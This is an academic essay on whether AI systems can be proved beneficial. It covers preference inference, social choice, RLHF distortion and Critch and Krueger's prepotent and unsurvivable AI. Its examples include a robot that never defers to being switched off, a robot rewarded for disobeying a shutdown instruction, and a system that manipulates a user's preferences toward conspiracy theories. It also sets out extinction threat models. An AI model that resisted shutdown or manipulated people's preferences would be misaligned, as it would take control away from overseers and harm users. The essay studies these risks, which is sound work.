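London and Heidari use the same model to explain how a well-meant system can wrong someone. A son might wrong his mother by installing a monitoring device because he values her safety above her privacy, though she values her privacy more. But pulling a friend off the wrong train is justified because you know where he wants to go, he doesn't know he is on the wrong train, there is no time to tell him, and the burden on him is small. AI systems could occasionally meet these conditions too, as with software that a person installs to stop herself from sending messages when she is drunk.

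### Compared with what?

Russell's desired theorem compares a person's life with the robot to her life without it. London and Heidari compare her options before and after an interaction. For a brief interaction, the two comparisons give nearly the same result, but over a year they can differ a lot, because her life would have changed even without the robot.

Suppose a man with a failing memory uses an AI assistant for a year, at the end of which his well-being is 55 on some agreed scale. The other numbers in this invented example depend on the baseline:

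| Baseline | Well-being in the baseline | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| His life a year ago | 60 | −5 |
| His life now without the assistant | 40 | +15 |
| His life now with a human carer at the same cost | 65 | −10 |

Comparing his life now with last year attributes his illness to the assistant. Comparing the assistant with a human carer sets a very high standard, because anything short of the best available option would count as a harm. Comparing his life with what it would be without the assistant is the natural way to measure what the assistant caused, but it makes a mediocre system look good whenever the alternative is bad. If people would face a risk of extinction without a system, this baseline should include that risk too.

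"Without the system" is also ambiguous. It can mean that one person goes without it or that nobody has it. London and Heidari worry that, as job openings move online, the firms that control the platforms can demand personal data in return for access. Each applicant may be better off using the platform than refusing, and yet all of them may be worse off than if employers had never moved online. (People in Mohseni's bargaining model can lose out in the same way.)

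A theorem also needs the baseline to be defined mathematically. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use an "inaction policy", under which the system always does nothing. They admit this is hard to define in practice. For instance, it is not obvious what doing nothing would mean for a news feed that has to show its users something.

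### Reading preferences from behaviour

Even if everyone agreed on the baseline and on measuring benefit by preferences, a machine would still have to find out what a person prefers. The first difficulty Critch and Krueger raised was that preferences are ill-defined. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's preferences.

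In one thought experiment, a machine already has a full description of what a person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Its task is to explain her behaviour using a reward function R, which gives the value to her of each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her skills and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) matches her behaviour exactly.

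For every R, there is a planner that fits a person's behaviour, because the planner can ignore R and output the person's actual behaviour. For example, a woman might buy a lottery ticket every week because she enjoys lotteries, because she wants money and misjudges the odds, or because she hates lottery tickets and always does what she likes least.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are about as simple as an explanation can be. In one, the person values nothing and simply acts as she does. In another, she values each of her actions for its own sake and never makes a mistake.

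Simplicity also doesn't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of R and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, her behaviour stays the same and the program barely grows. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would find sensible is more complex. It would have to specify her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways her when she decides what to pay for wine.

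The model of behaviour that researchers most often use in AI alignment, Boltzmann rationality, has the same ambiguity. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to

exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where U is her utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability the same. Researchers take β to be positive, which is sensible, but they could not have learned this from her choices.

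Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. If a machine makes none, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Asking the person does not solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour that the machine has to interpret.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, and they hope that a machine given a few of these and enough data could infer the rest. So under the theorem, machines can learn preferences, but only with an assumption about human rationality that cannot be derived from behaviour alone. In an assistance game, that assumption is part of the machine's model of the human.

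A person could have a definite R that nobody can identify, so the theorem does not show that preferences are ill-defined. Some of the psychology that Armstrong and Mindermann cite gives more reason to doubt that preferences are well-defined. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If what counts as a mistake depends on which argument a person heard last, there may be no single R for a machine to find.

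### Options a person cannot rank

A person who makes no mistakes can still lack a complete ranking of her options. Suppose she cares about income and time with her family, and she scores job A at 8 for income and 2 for family, and job B at 3 and 8. If she has to choose, she might give income a weight w and family a weight 1 − w, and then she takes job A whenever w is above about 0.55. If her weights change from day to day, her choice can change too. She isn't indifferent between the jobs, because then a slightly higher salary for job A would make her prefer it, whereas here it only slightly lowers the value of w above which she takes it.

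Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study such a person playing an assistance game. If she must pick one option every time, and her weights vary slightly around an average, she looks to the robot like someone who makes random errors. The errors seem larger where the trade-off is sharper.

She can lose control of the robot as a result. In the paper's version of the off-switch game, deferring to someone who seems to make errors is never the best choice for a robot that keeps only a single best estimate of that person's utility. In 1,000 simulated games where robots each learned from 30 noisy choices, this kind of robot never deferred. The paper adds that developers usually train language models on forced choices, in which raters must pick the better of two answers and cannot call them incomparable.

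Their remedy is to let people say so. The robot then tracks several utilities, and one action dominates another only if it is better on all of them. If the human is rational, no other action dominates deferring to her, whether or not the robot is uncertain about her utilities.

That is weaker than the original off-switch theorem. If the robot's proposal and the status quo are incomparable, no option dominates acting at once either. Benavoli and colleagues say the robot remains undecided in such cases and takes no action, but dominance alone does not require this. The robot needs an extra rule to wait when it is undecided.

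If a person's preferences are incomplete, b(i, w) becomes a list of gains and losses instead of a single number, with one item for each thing she cares about. A guarantee that she doesn't lose then has to hold for every item. Moving her from job B to job A is neither a benefit nor a harm under this definition. A proof that covers only clear improvements would not apply to many of the decisions she most wants help with.

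People may also think some goods completely outrank others. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means enough small gains can outweigh any large one. Benavoli and colleagues give up this property so that an instruction to shut down always comes first. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for obeying the instruction and up to 30 for each task it completes. With four tasks left, it could get 120 points by disobeying. Making the reward for obedience infinite would not help, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 30, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, which compares options by obedience first and considers the tasks only if there is a tie.

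Absolute priorities cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for a coffee. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot on board in case the autopilot switches off. The problem is harder for benefit in general. If a person's survival had absolute priority over her enjoyment, a trip to the seaside that added even slightly to her risk of death could not benefit her in expectation, however much she enjoyed it.

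### Preferences that the system can change

The second difficulty that Critch and Krueger name is that preferences are plastic, meaning that they can change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change both what a person knows and what she cares about. Beforehand, a person cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, and afterwards she may judge her life by different values. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), compares such a choice to a decision on behalf of a group made up of the person's past, present and future selves. He combines their different utilities by giving each a weight, so the answer depends on the weights.

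An AI system makes the problem worse if it can influence the preferences by which people later judge it. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, model this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. They assume the system knows every reward function the person could have and how each arises, so this difficulty is separate from the limits on learning in the last section.

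In one example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth +100 by his new preferences. If the system plans at least three steps ahead and maximizes the sum of these values, its best strategy is to convert him.

Most people would object to this, but the numbers alone don't justify the objection. They could equally describe a boy who hates his first music lesson and then comes to love music. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not determine which preferences should count. They compare eight possible definitions of alignment, and each has a serious weakness:

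| Definition | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the system can gain even more by manipulating her |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown, or make her later self miserable |
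| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have had without the system | It ignores any improvement the system could make to her preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment, which must develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her present preferences, for one step only | The system is less capable and may still choose clickbait, whose costs come later |
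| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that satisfies all of them |

A system that goes by a person's initial preferences gains nothing from manipulating them, but it can still serve the person badly. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy, so the system encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still goes by what he wanted at the start.

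ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, comes closest to a guarantee of benefit. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. The system's policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

for every set of preferences θ the person could come to have, where EU_θ is expected utility by those preferences. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without making things worse for another. Treating each possible θ as a separate self, no self expects to lose compared with inaction.

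But Bob's two possible selves disagree completely, so the system can only leave him alone. Under the same rule, the music teacher couldn't teach the boy, because his initial preferences count against every lesson. Carroll and colleagues see a choice between allowing only unambiguous improvements, which may rule out most useful actions, and making contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without settling the theory. That is a good reason to expect useful assistants, but a proof would still require us to specify which trade-offs are acceptable.

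### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They want each system to meet normative standards that suit its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow standards specific to that task, and a general-purpose assistant would try to be what a good assistant ideally is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in part that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Someone may want a job because she considers it honest work. A utility function that records only her choice omits that reason, so it gives a machine no basis for predicting that she will change her mind when she learns that the firm cheats its customers. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a machine that maximises a user's utility has no reason to refuse a cruel request. And because preferences change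 over time and between contexts, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think they cannot guide a system that helps with all parts of a person's life. They accept that machines can learn rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a single scale.

Norms can distinguish between cases that preferences cannot. People expect a music teacher to change a pupil's tastes, but they don't expect a news service to turn its readers into conspiracy theorists. A designer could build these expectations into the two systems without deciding which version of Bob, or of the boy, has the authority to judge.

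But norms need justification too. The traditional ideal of a good servant included deference that few people would now defend, and an ideal of a good assistant could contain similar mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this problem and propose that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards, including contested ones. They present this as part of a research agenda and do not claim to have a decisive argument for it.

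The people negotiating would need reasons to accept one standard over another. An obvious reason is that the standard would make their lives go better, but judging that requires an account of what makes a life go better, which norms were supposed to replace. They could also appeal to fairness or respect, which may justify a standard even if it benefits nobody. Proving that a system meets such a standard would not prove that it benefits the person using it, just as a doctor can follow every rule of her profession and still fail to help a patient.

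## From one person's benefit to everyone's

Even a machine with exact information about what benefits each person would still need a way to handle conflicts between people's interests. This is Critch and Krueger's third difficulty, that people's preferences do not all agree.

Suppose a machine can carry out one of three policies, each of which affects Ines, Jack and Kofi. The numbers are invented and show each person's gain or loss compared with the status quo, which is therefore (0, 0, 0).

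| Policy | Ines | Jack | Kofi | Total | Worst-off person | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −1 | 19 | −1 | none, because Kofi loses |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 9 |

A machine that maximises the total picks A. One that does the best it can for whoever ends up worst off picks B. One that maximises the product of the gains, a rule from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, picks C.

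Requiring that nobody lose excludes A, but it can't rank B and C. Both are Pareto improvements on the status quo, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses, but Jack does better under C, while Ines and Kofi do better under B. The requirement also gives every person a veto, and among eight billion people, nearly any large policy would leave somebody worse off.

The rules need different information. Suppose someone multiplies all of Kofi's numbers by 100, which changes the units but nothing about his life. The totals become −80 for A, 204 for B and 110 for C, so the machine now picks B instead of A. The product rule still picks C. To add up benefits, a machine needs a common scale for different people's lives, which it can't get from their behaviour.

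*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists such comparisons among the open problems for machines that serve several people. Another is what to do about evil preferences, since a machine that counts every preference would treat a sadist's enjoyment as a reason for cruelty. Positional goods, which people value because they have more of them than others do, are also a problem. If Ines and Jack each want to be the richer of the two, no policy can satisfy both.

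### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid comparing people's utilities is to use only their rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how little this allows. Let ≻ᵢ be person i's ranking of the options, and let F be a rule that turns everybody's rankings (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) into one social ranking ≻. Arrow imposed four conditions:

- F gives an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings.
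- The social ranking covers every pair of options and is transitive, so if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.
- If x ≻ᵢ y for every person i, then x ≻ y.
- Whether x ≻ y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With at least three options and a finite number of people, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. That is, there is one person d such that x ≻ y whenever x ≻_d y, whatever anyone else prefers.

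A machine that acts for everyone on the basis of rankings must therefore violate at least one condition, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
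|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Under ranked pairs, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. These results form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest, X over Y, and Y wins.

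The Borda count violates the independence condition. If all 23 voters moved X to last place without changing their minds about Y and Z, Y would beat Z by 36 points to 33. Whoever controls the list of options can exploit this.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, has the same weakness. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a single reward function to the pooled choices, and train the model to score well on it. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the reward function ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would, given unlimited data and no restriction on its form. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding several near-copies of one answer can also change the other answers' scores.

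### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi started from utilities instead of rankings. Suppose each person i prefers prospects with a higher expected utility Uᵢ, the machine maximises the expected value of some function W, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the machine. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem then states that

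W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c,

where the weights wᵢ and c are constants. If the machine also sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

The theorem requires the machine to assign relative weights to people's benefits, but it doesn't determine those weights, so somebody has to choose them. Every policy in the three-person example maximises some weighted sum. Equal weights select A, weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for Ines, Jack and Kofi select B, and weights of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.75 select C.

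Harsanyi's conditions also exclude some ways of caring about equality. A fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives two people the same expected utilities as (5, 5) for certain. Both people are indifferent between the two options, so the machine has to rank them equally. A machine designed to protect the worst-off person in each outcome would choose (5, 5), because the coin toss is sure to leave one of them with 0. The theorem therefore fits benefit in expectation much better than benefit in outcome.

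### When people have different beliefs

People who share a machine may also disagree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what a machine should do for two parties with different utilities and different beliefs. He wanted to make it easier for parties such as two nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. His answer concerns Pareto-optimal policies, where no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

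In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives everything to Alice when the cake looks red and everything to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both would choose this bet over an equal split.

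Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that no machine with fixed weights can do as well for both parties in this case. After observing o, a Pareto-optimal machine has to choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂],

where Pⱼ(o) is the probability that party j's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed, and Eⱼ is an expectation according to party j's beliefs. The machine judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and it shifts weight towards whoever predicted events better. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Once the cake looks red, the ratio is 9 to 1 in her favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and halving it scores 20.

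The proof treats the machine as if it were unsure which party's view of the world was correct. In this hypothetical problem, a coin weighted w₁ to w₂ decides at the start whether the first party's beliefs and utilities hold or the second party's do. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best policy for this problem for some choice of weights. As the machine observes more, Bayes' rule shifts the odds towards the party that predicts better, which also gives that party's utilities more weight. If the parties share the same beliefs, the odds stay at w₁ to w₂, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

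Bob may not accept this once he has lost the bet. Critch and Russell note that such agreements help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. The losses can also build up. Suppose that on each of fifty days, Alice gave a 60% probability to what the machine went on to observe, and Bob gave it 50%. Her weight relative to his would grow by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Bob would lose nearly all his influence for being a slightly worse forecaster. If he forecasts badly because he had poor schooling or a censored press, few people would consider that a reason to care less about his welfare. The agreement would also affect people born later, who never made the bet.

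Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total of 30 and leaves one of them with nothing, whereas halving the cake would produce a total of 40 and give both of them a share. The bet still benefits both in expectation according to their own beliefs, so any guarantee of benefit in expectation must specify whose probabilities it uses.

Critch doesn't present Pareto optimality as sufficient. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, since any change would leave the favoured party worse off. A workable agreement would have to give each party at least what it could get without one. He also lists honesty as an open problem, because parties could gain by exaggerating what they would get on their own or by misreporting their beliefs.

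### The incentive to misreport

In an assistance game with one person and one robot, both receive the same payoff, so the person has an incentive to reveal her preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people. The robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person, while each person maximises only her own. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and a person can gain by misleading the robot.

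Every rule in the three-person example gives somebody a reason to lie:

- If the machine maximises the total, Kofi can claim that A would cost him 20 instead of 1. The machine then picks C, and he gains 1 instead of losing 1.
- If it protects the worst-off person, Jack can claim that B is worth nothing to him. It then picks C, and he gains 9 instead of 2.
- If it maximises the product, Ines can claim that C is worth only 0.5 to her. It then picks B, and she gains 2 instead of 1.

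This is an instance of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. As *Complexity of Mechanism Design* states it, if there are at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, there are always preferences for which someone does better by misreporting their own.

In Fickinger and colleagues' version, people first act for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot acts for everyone. If people care little about what they earn in the first stage, Gibbard's result applies. Any deterministic rule that gives each person a best strategy regardless of what others do must either restrict the robot to two courses of action or let one person choose what it does.

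The researchers also used a small grid world with two people to test a standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour. The second person did best by taking the route she preferred when her goals overlapped with the first person's. When the first person wanted something quite different, a solver found a misleading route that served the second person better.

Lying is less attractive when it is expensive. Suppose each person pulls one of several levers T times and keeps the rewards, and the robot then pulls one lever once for everybody. Let R be a person's reward from her favourite lever and d the gap between that and her next best. Every misleading pull costs her at least d, and she can't gain more than R by influencing the robot. If she is honest in less than a fraction γ of her pulls, her lies cost her more than (1 − γ)Td. They therefore cannot pay once

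T > R / ((1 − γ)d).

For example, with R = 0.5, d = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a person who makes more than 50 pulls will be worse off if they mislead the robot in more than 10% of them. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions.

This result is encouraging for a robot that helps a team with its work, but less so for very capable systems, because the more work a machine does, the smaller the share that people earn themselves. A system that ran most of an economy would be close to the case where Gibbard's result applies.

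Even when people act honestly, a choice between two levers shows which one they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose Ines and Jack each value lever X at 0.51 and lever Y at 0.49, while Kofi values only Y, at 1. The totals are 1.02 for X and 1.98 for Y. If Ines and Jack instead valued X at 1 and Y at 0, X would have the higher total, by 2 to 1. In both cases the robot sees two people who always pull X and one who always pulls Y, so it can't tell from their choices which lever has the higher total.

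### How much pooled choices can hide

The same loss of information affects language models trained on ratings. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large it can be. They assume that each user gives each answer x a utility u(x) between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the Boltzmann model of choice again, applied to two options, with β measuring reliability. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

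If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when the number of possible answers is large. The formula gives the following values:

| β | Chance that a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Smallest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
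| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

More reliable users make the problem worse. We can infer something about the stakes from a user's errors if they err more often when the stakes are small. If they almost never err, we can learn only how they rank the options.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. Yet every answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the minority's near-certain votes for the special answer cancel out the majority's weak tendency to vote against it. Gölz and colleagues choose the proportions so that the cancellation is exact. Each comparison is then equivalent to a fair coin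 toss, so no method can find the special answer except by luck.

For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, twice the minimum possible. Developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen because the reward function may fit comparisons with a popular answer that the constraint almost never lets the model give, and so misrank two answers that the model can give.

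Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves D(β) exactly, with or without the constraint. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. Even the permitted mix with the highest average utility can't beat it, which limits how much higher that mix's average utility can be.

In several papers from 2026, researchers look for ways around the bound. One way is to ask each person for more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them, and to optimise for fairness as well as for the average.

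*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes much less about preferences and lets each user repeat the same comparison on the same task. If g is the smallest gap between two models' average utilities, the number of repetitions needed to rank the models correctly grows only as log(1/g), and no method can improve on that rate. A simpler method, which averages the best-fitting estimates for each user, needs at least on the order of 1/g² repetitions. But even a few repetitions may be hard to get. In January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

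Developers can also give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that achieves D(β) for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap and each user makes only one comparison. Each group's result is measured against the best single mix of answers for that group. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. If a group's members share a favourite that the system can serve, that group's distortion approaches 1.

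Personalisation removes a disagreement only when each person can have something different. Two people can drink different coffees, but they share the same climate, and a policy on dangerous technology applies to both of them.

Like the 63% guarantee for assistance games, these bounds don't prove benefit, since a share of the best possible result can be less than people had before. Some people can also lose even when the average is high. Kofi loses under Policy A, which has the best average of the three.

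### Choosing a rule anyway

Conitzer and colleagues, including Russell, draw a more hopeful lesson from social choice theory. They argue that when people submit rankings, designers must weaken the independence condition to avoid dictators and vetoes, but that many usable rules remain once they do. Researchers have studied the strengths and weaknesses of these rules for decades, so AI developers can build on that work.

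The field's advice extends beyond the voting rule. When deciding whom to ask, developers could select a representative panel, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint delegates. They could collect ratings or approvals instead of comparisons. On a controversial question, the system could list several answers or give different answers on different occasions. Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled process to be fairer, to miss fewer important considerations and to win broader support.

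A developer who ignores these problems still combines people's preferences somehow. RLHF does it with something like the Borda count, whether or not anyone chose that rule. Since developers can't avoid using some rule, it is better to choose one deliberately. For people who build systems, this is a convincing reply to the impossibility theorems.

It helps less with proving that a system benefits everyone. A designer could prove that a system follows a certain voting rule, but every rule that can decide between B and C overrides somebody's preference. A majority vote between A and the status quo would leave Kofi worse off, though he might still accept the result because he considers the procedure fair. The proof would then establish that the system is legitimate in his eyes, which is valuable but different from benefiting him.

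### Who counts as humanity

Conitzer and colleagues start from a population of stakeholders, everyone the system will affect. They add that small children and non-human animals may need representatives, because it is hard to ask them what they prefer. People not yet born could also have representatives, but which people will exist depends on what the system does.

Suppose an AI system helps a government choose between two economic plans. Under the careful plan, the billion people born in the next century have lives worth 80 units each. The fast plan makes everyone alive today slightly richer but uses up resources, so the billion people born under it have lives worth 40 units each. They will be different people from those born under the careful plan, because over time the choice of plan affects who meets whom and when they have children.

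The fast plan seems clearly worse for the future, but it is hard to find anyone it harms. Compared with the careful plan, it benefits everyone alive today. It also doesn't make the future people with lives worth 40 worse off, because their lives are worth living and they would never have existed under the careful plan. The people who would have had lives worth 80 never exist, so they lose nothing. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

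In the notation for guarantees, b(i, w) compares person i's life in outcome w with her life in the baseline. If she exists in only one of the two, half of the comparison is missing. There are several ways to repair the definition, and all of them have a cost:

- The definition could count only people who exist in both cases. The fast plan then passes, along with any other policy whose costs fall entirely on people it brings into existence.
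- It could treat not existing as a life worth zero. Creating someone with a good life then benefits her, but preventing such a person from being born counts as a loss. Almost any system that changes who is born would fail the requirement that nobody lose.
- It could compare whole populations by their total or average well-being. This condemns the fast plan, but it also allows losses like Kofi's, and a system could raise the total just by adding people.

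A theorem could cover only people alive when the system starts. That would make the claim precise, but it would guarantee nothing for later generations. The choice also matters for extinction, because most of the people extinction would deprive of a life may not exist yet.

"Benefits humanity" can also mean that humanity gains as a group, even when some of its members lose. People speak this way about a firm that prospers after dismissing some of its staff. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If Ines, Jack and Kofi could transfer their gains like money, Ines and Jack could each give Kofi 1.5 after policy A, leaving the three with 8.5, 8.5 and 2. Each would then have at least as much as under policy B.

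But a change passes the test if the winners could pay, even if they never do. If they keep their gains, Kofi is still at −1, even if humanity as a whole has benefited. If they do pay, each person gains, and we don't need to appeal to the group. A provably beneficial system would therefore have to be proved to deliver the compensation.

Some things, though, belong to a group but to none of its members. A language can outlive all its current speakers if others learn it in time. Similarly, no individual alone has the ability to avoid human extinction. Humanity could keep that ability while many people's lives got worse, or lose it years before anyone noticed a difference in their own life.

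## What it means to keep the ability to avoid extinction

Critch and Krueger's first claim is that a system that benefits everyone should leave people able to avoid extinction. This requires more than letting them survive for now, because people can be alive and well when nothing they do could save their species.

### Prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the change doesn't count as stopping it.

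A technology can meet the first condition without the second. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagines an AI salesman that goes door to door offering solar panels so cheap that fossil fuels become unnecessary. That would transform geopolitics, but people could stop the salesman by not answering the door, so it isn't prepotent.

A system can be prepotent without being more intelligent than people in every way. Critch and Krueger describe a system that outperforms all human scientists and engineers together, one that copies itself too fast for people to intervene, and one that persuades nations to hand over their resources. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch adds that people may come to depend on a technology too heavily to give it up. He thinks humanity could probably abandon electricity if everyone decided to, but only with great difficulty.

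An AI system is unsurvivable if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Every unsurvivable system is prepotent, but Critch can imagine a prepotent system that is survivable. It might build infrastructure around the world and look after everyone's health and education forever, and nobody would be able to stop it. He still considers building such a system a dangerous goal, because people would die if they tried and failed.

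Critch and Krueger also describe "extinctive" AI, under which humanity dies out even though it could have prevented this at every point until the end. Suppose people came to prefer AI companions to families and stopped having children. This case would be extinctive only if technology kept births possible until the end, because otherwise humanity could no longer save itself once the last generation was too old to have children. Critch and Krueger say the category may be very important, but they set it aside and often use "extinction" to mean involuntary extinction.

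A system can also become unsurvivable after deployment without changing, because the ability to avoid extinction depends on people's condition as well as on what the machine can do. If a war destroyed much of humanity's resources, people might no longer be able to withstand a machine they could have withstood before. Critch and Krueger also worry that people could become physically and mentally weaker if machines did most of their work, and then mismanage dangerous technologies earlier generations had left them.

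### The Human Fragility Argument

Critch and Krueger expect a prepotent system to be unsurvivable unless people make an effort to prevent it. Their argument, which they call the Human Fragility Argument, has four steps:

1. People can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions.
2. Most possible future states of the Earth fall outside that range.
3. A prepotent system changes the Earth on a global scale, and people can't stop it.
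4. Without any effort to make the system safe, it is therefore likely to bring about a state in which people can't survive.

The first step is hard to dispute. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and tolerable levels of temperature, pressure and radiation, whereas machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Even if a system is unlikely to upset any particular condition, it could upset at least one of many. For example, if it had a 5% chance of upsetting each of twenty conditions, independently, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 64%.

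The last step needs an extra assumption about how the system is selected. Suppose the Earth has a million possible future states and people could survive in a thousand of them. A system that picked one at random would have a 99.9% chance of causing extinction. But a system that nearly always brought about one of the thousand would be fairly safe, even though most states would still be deadly.

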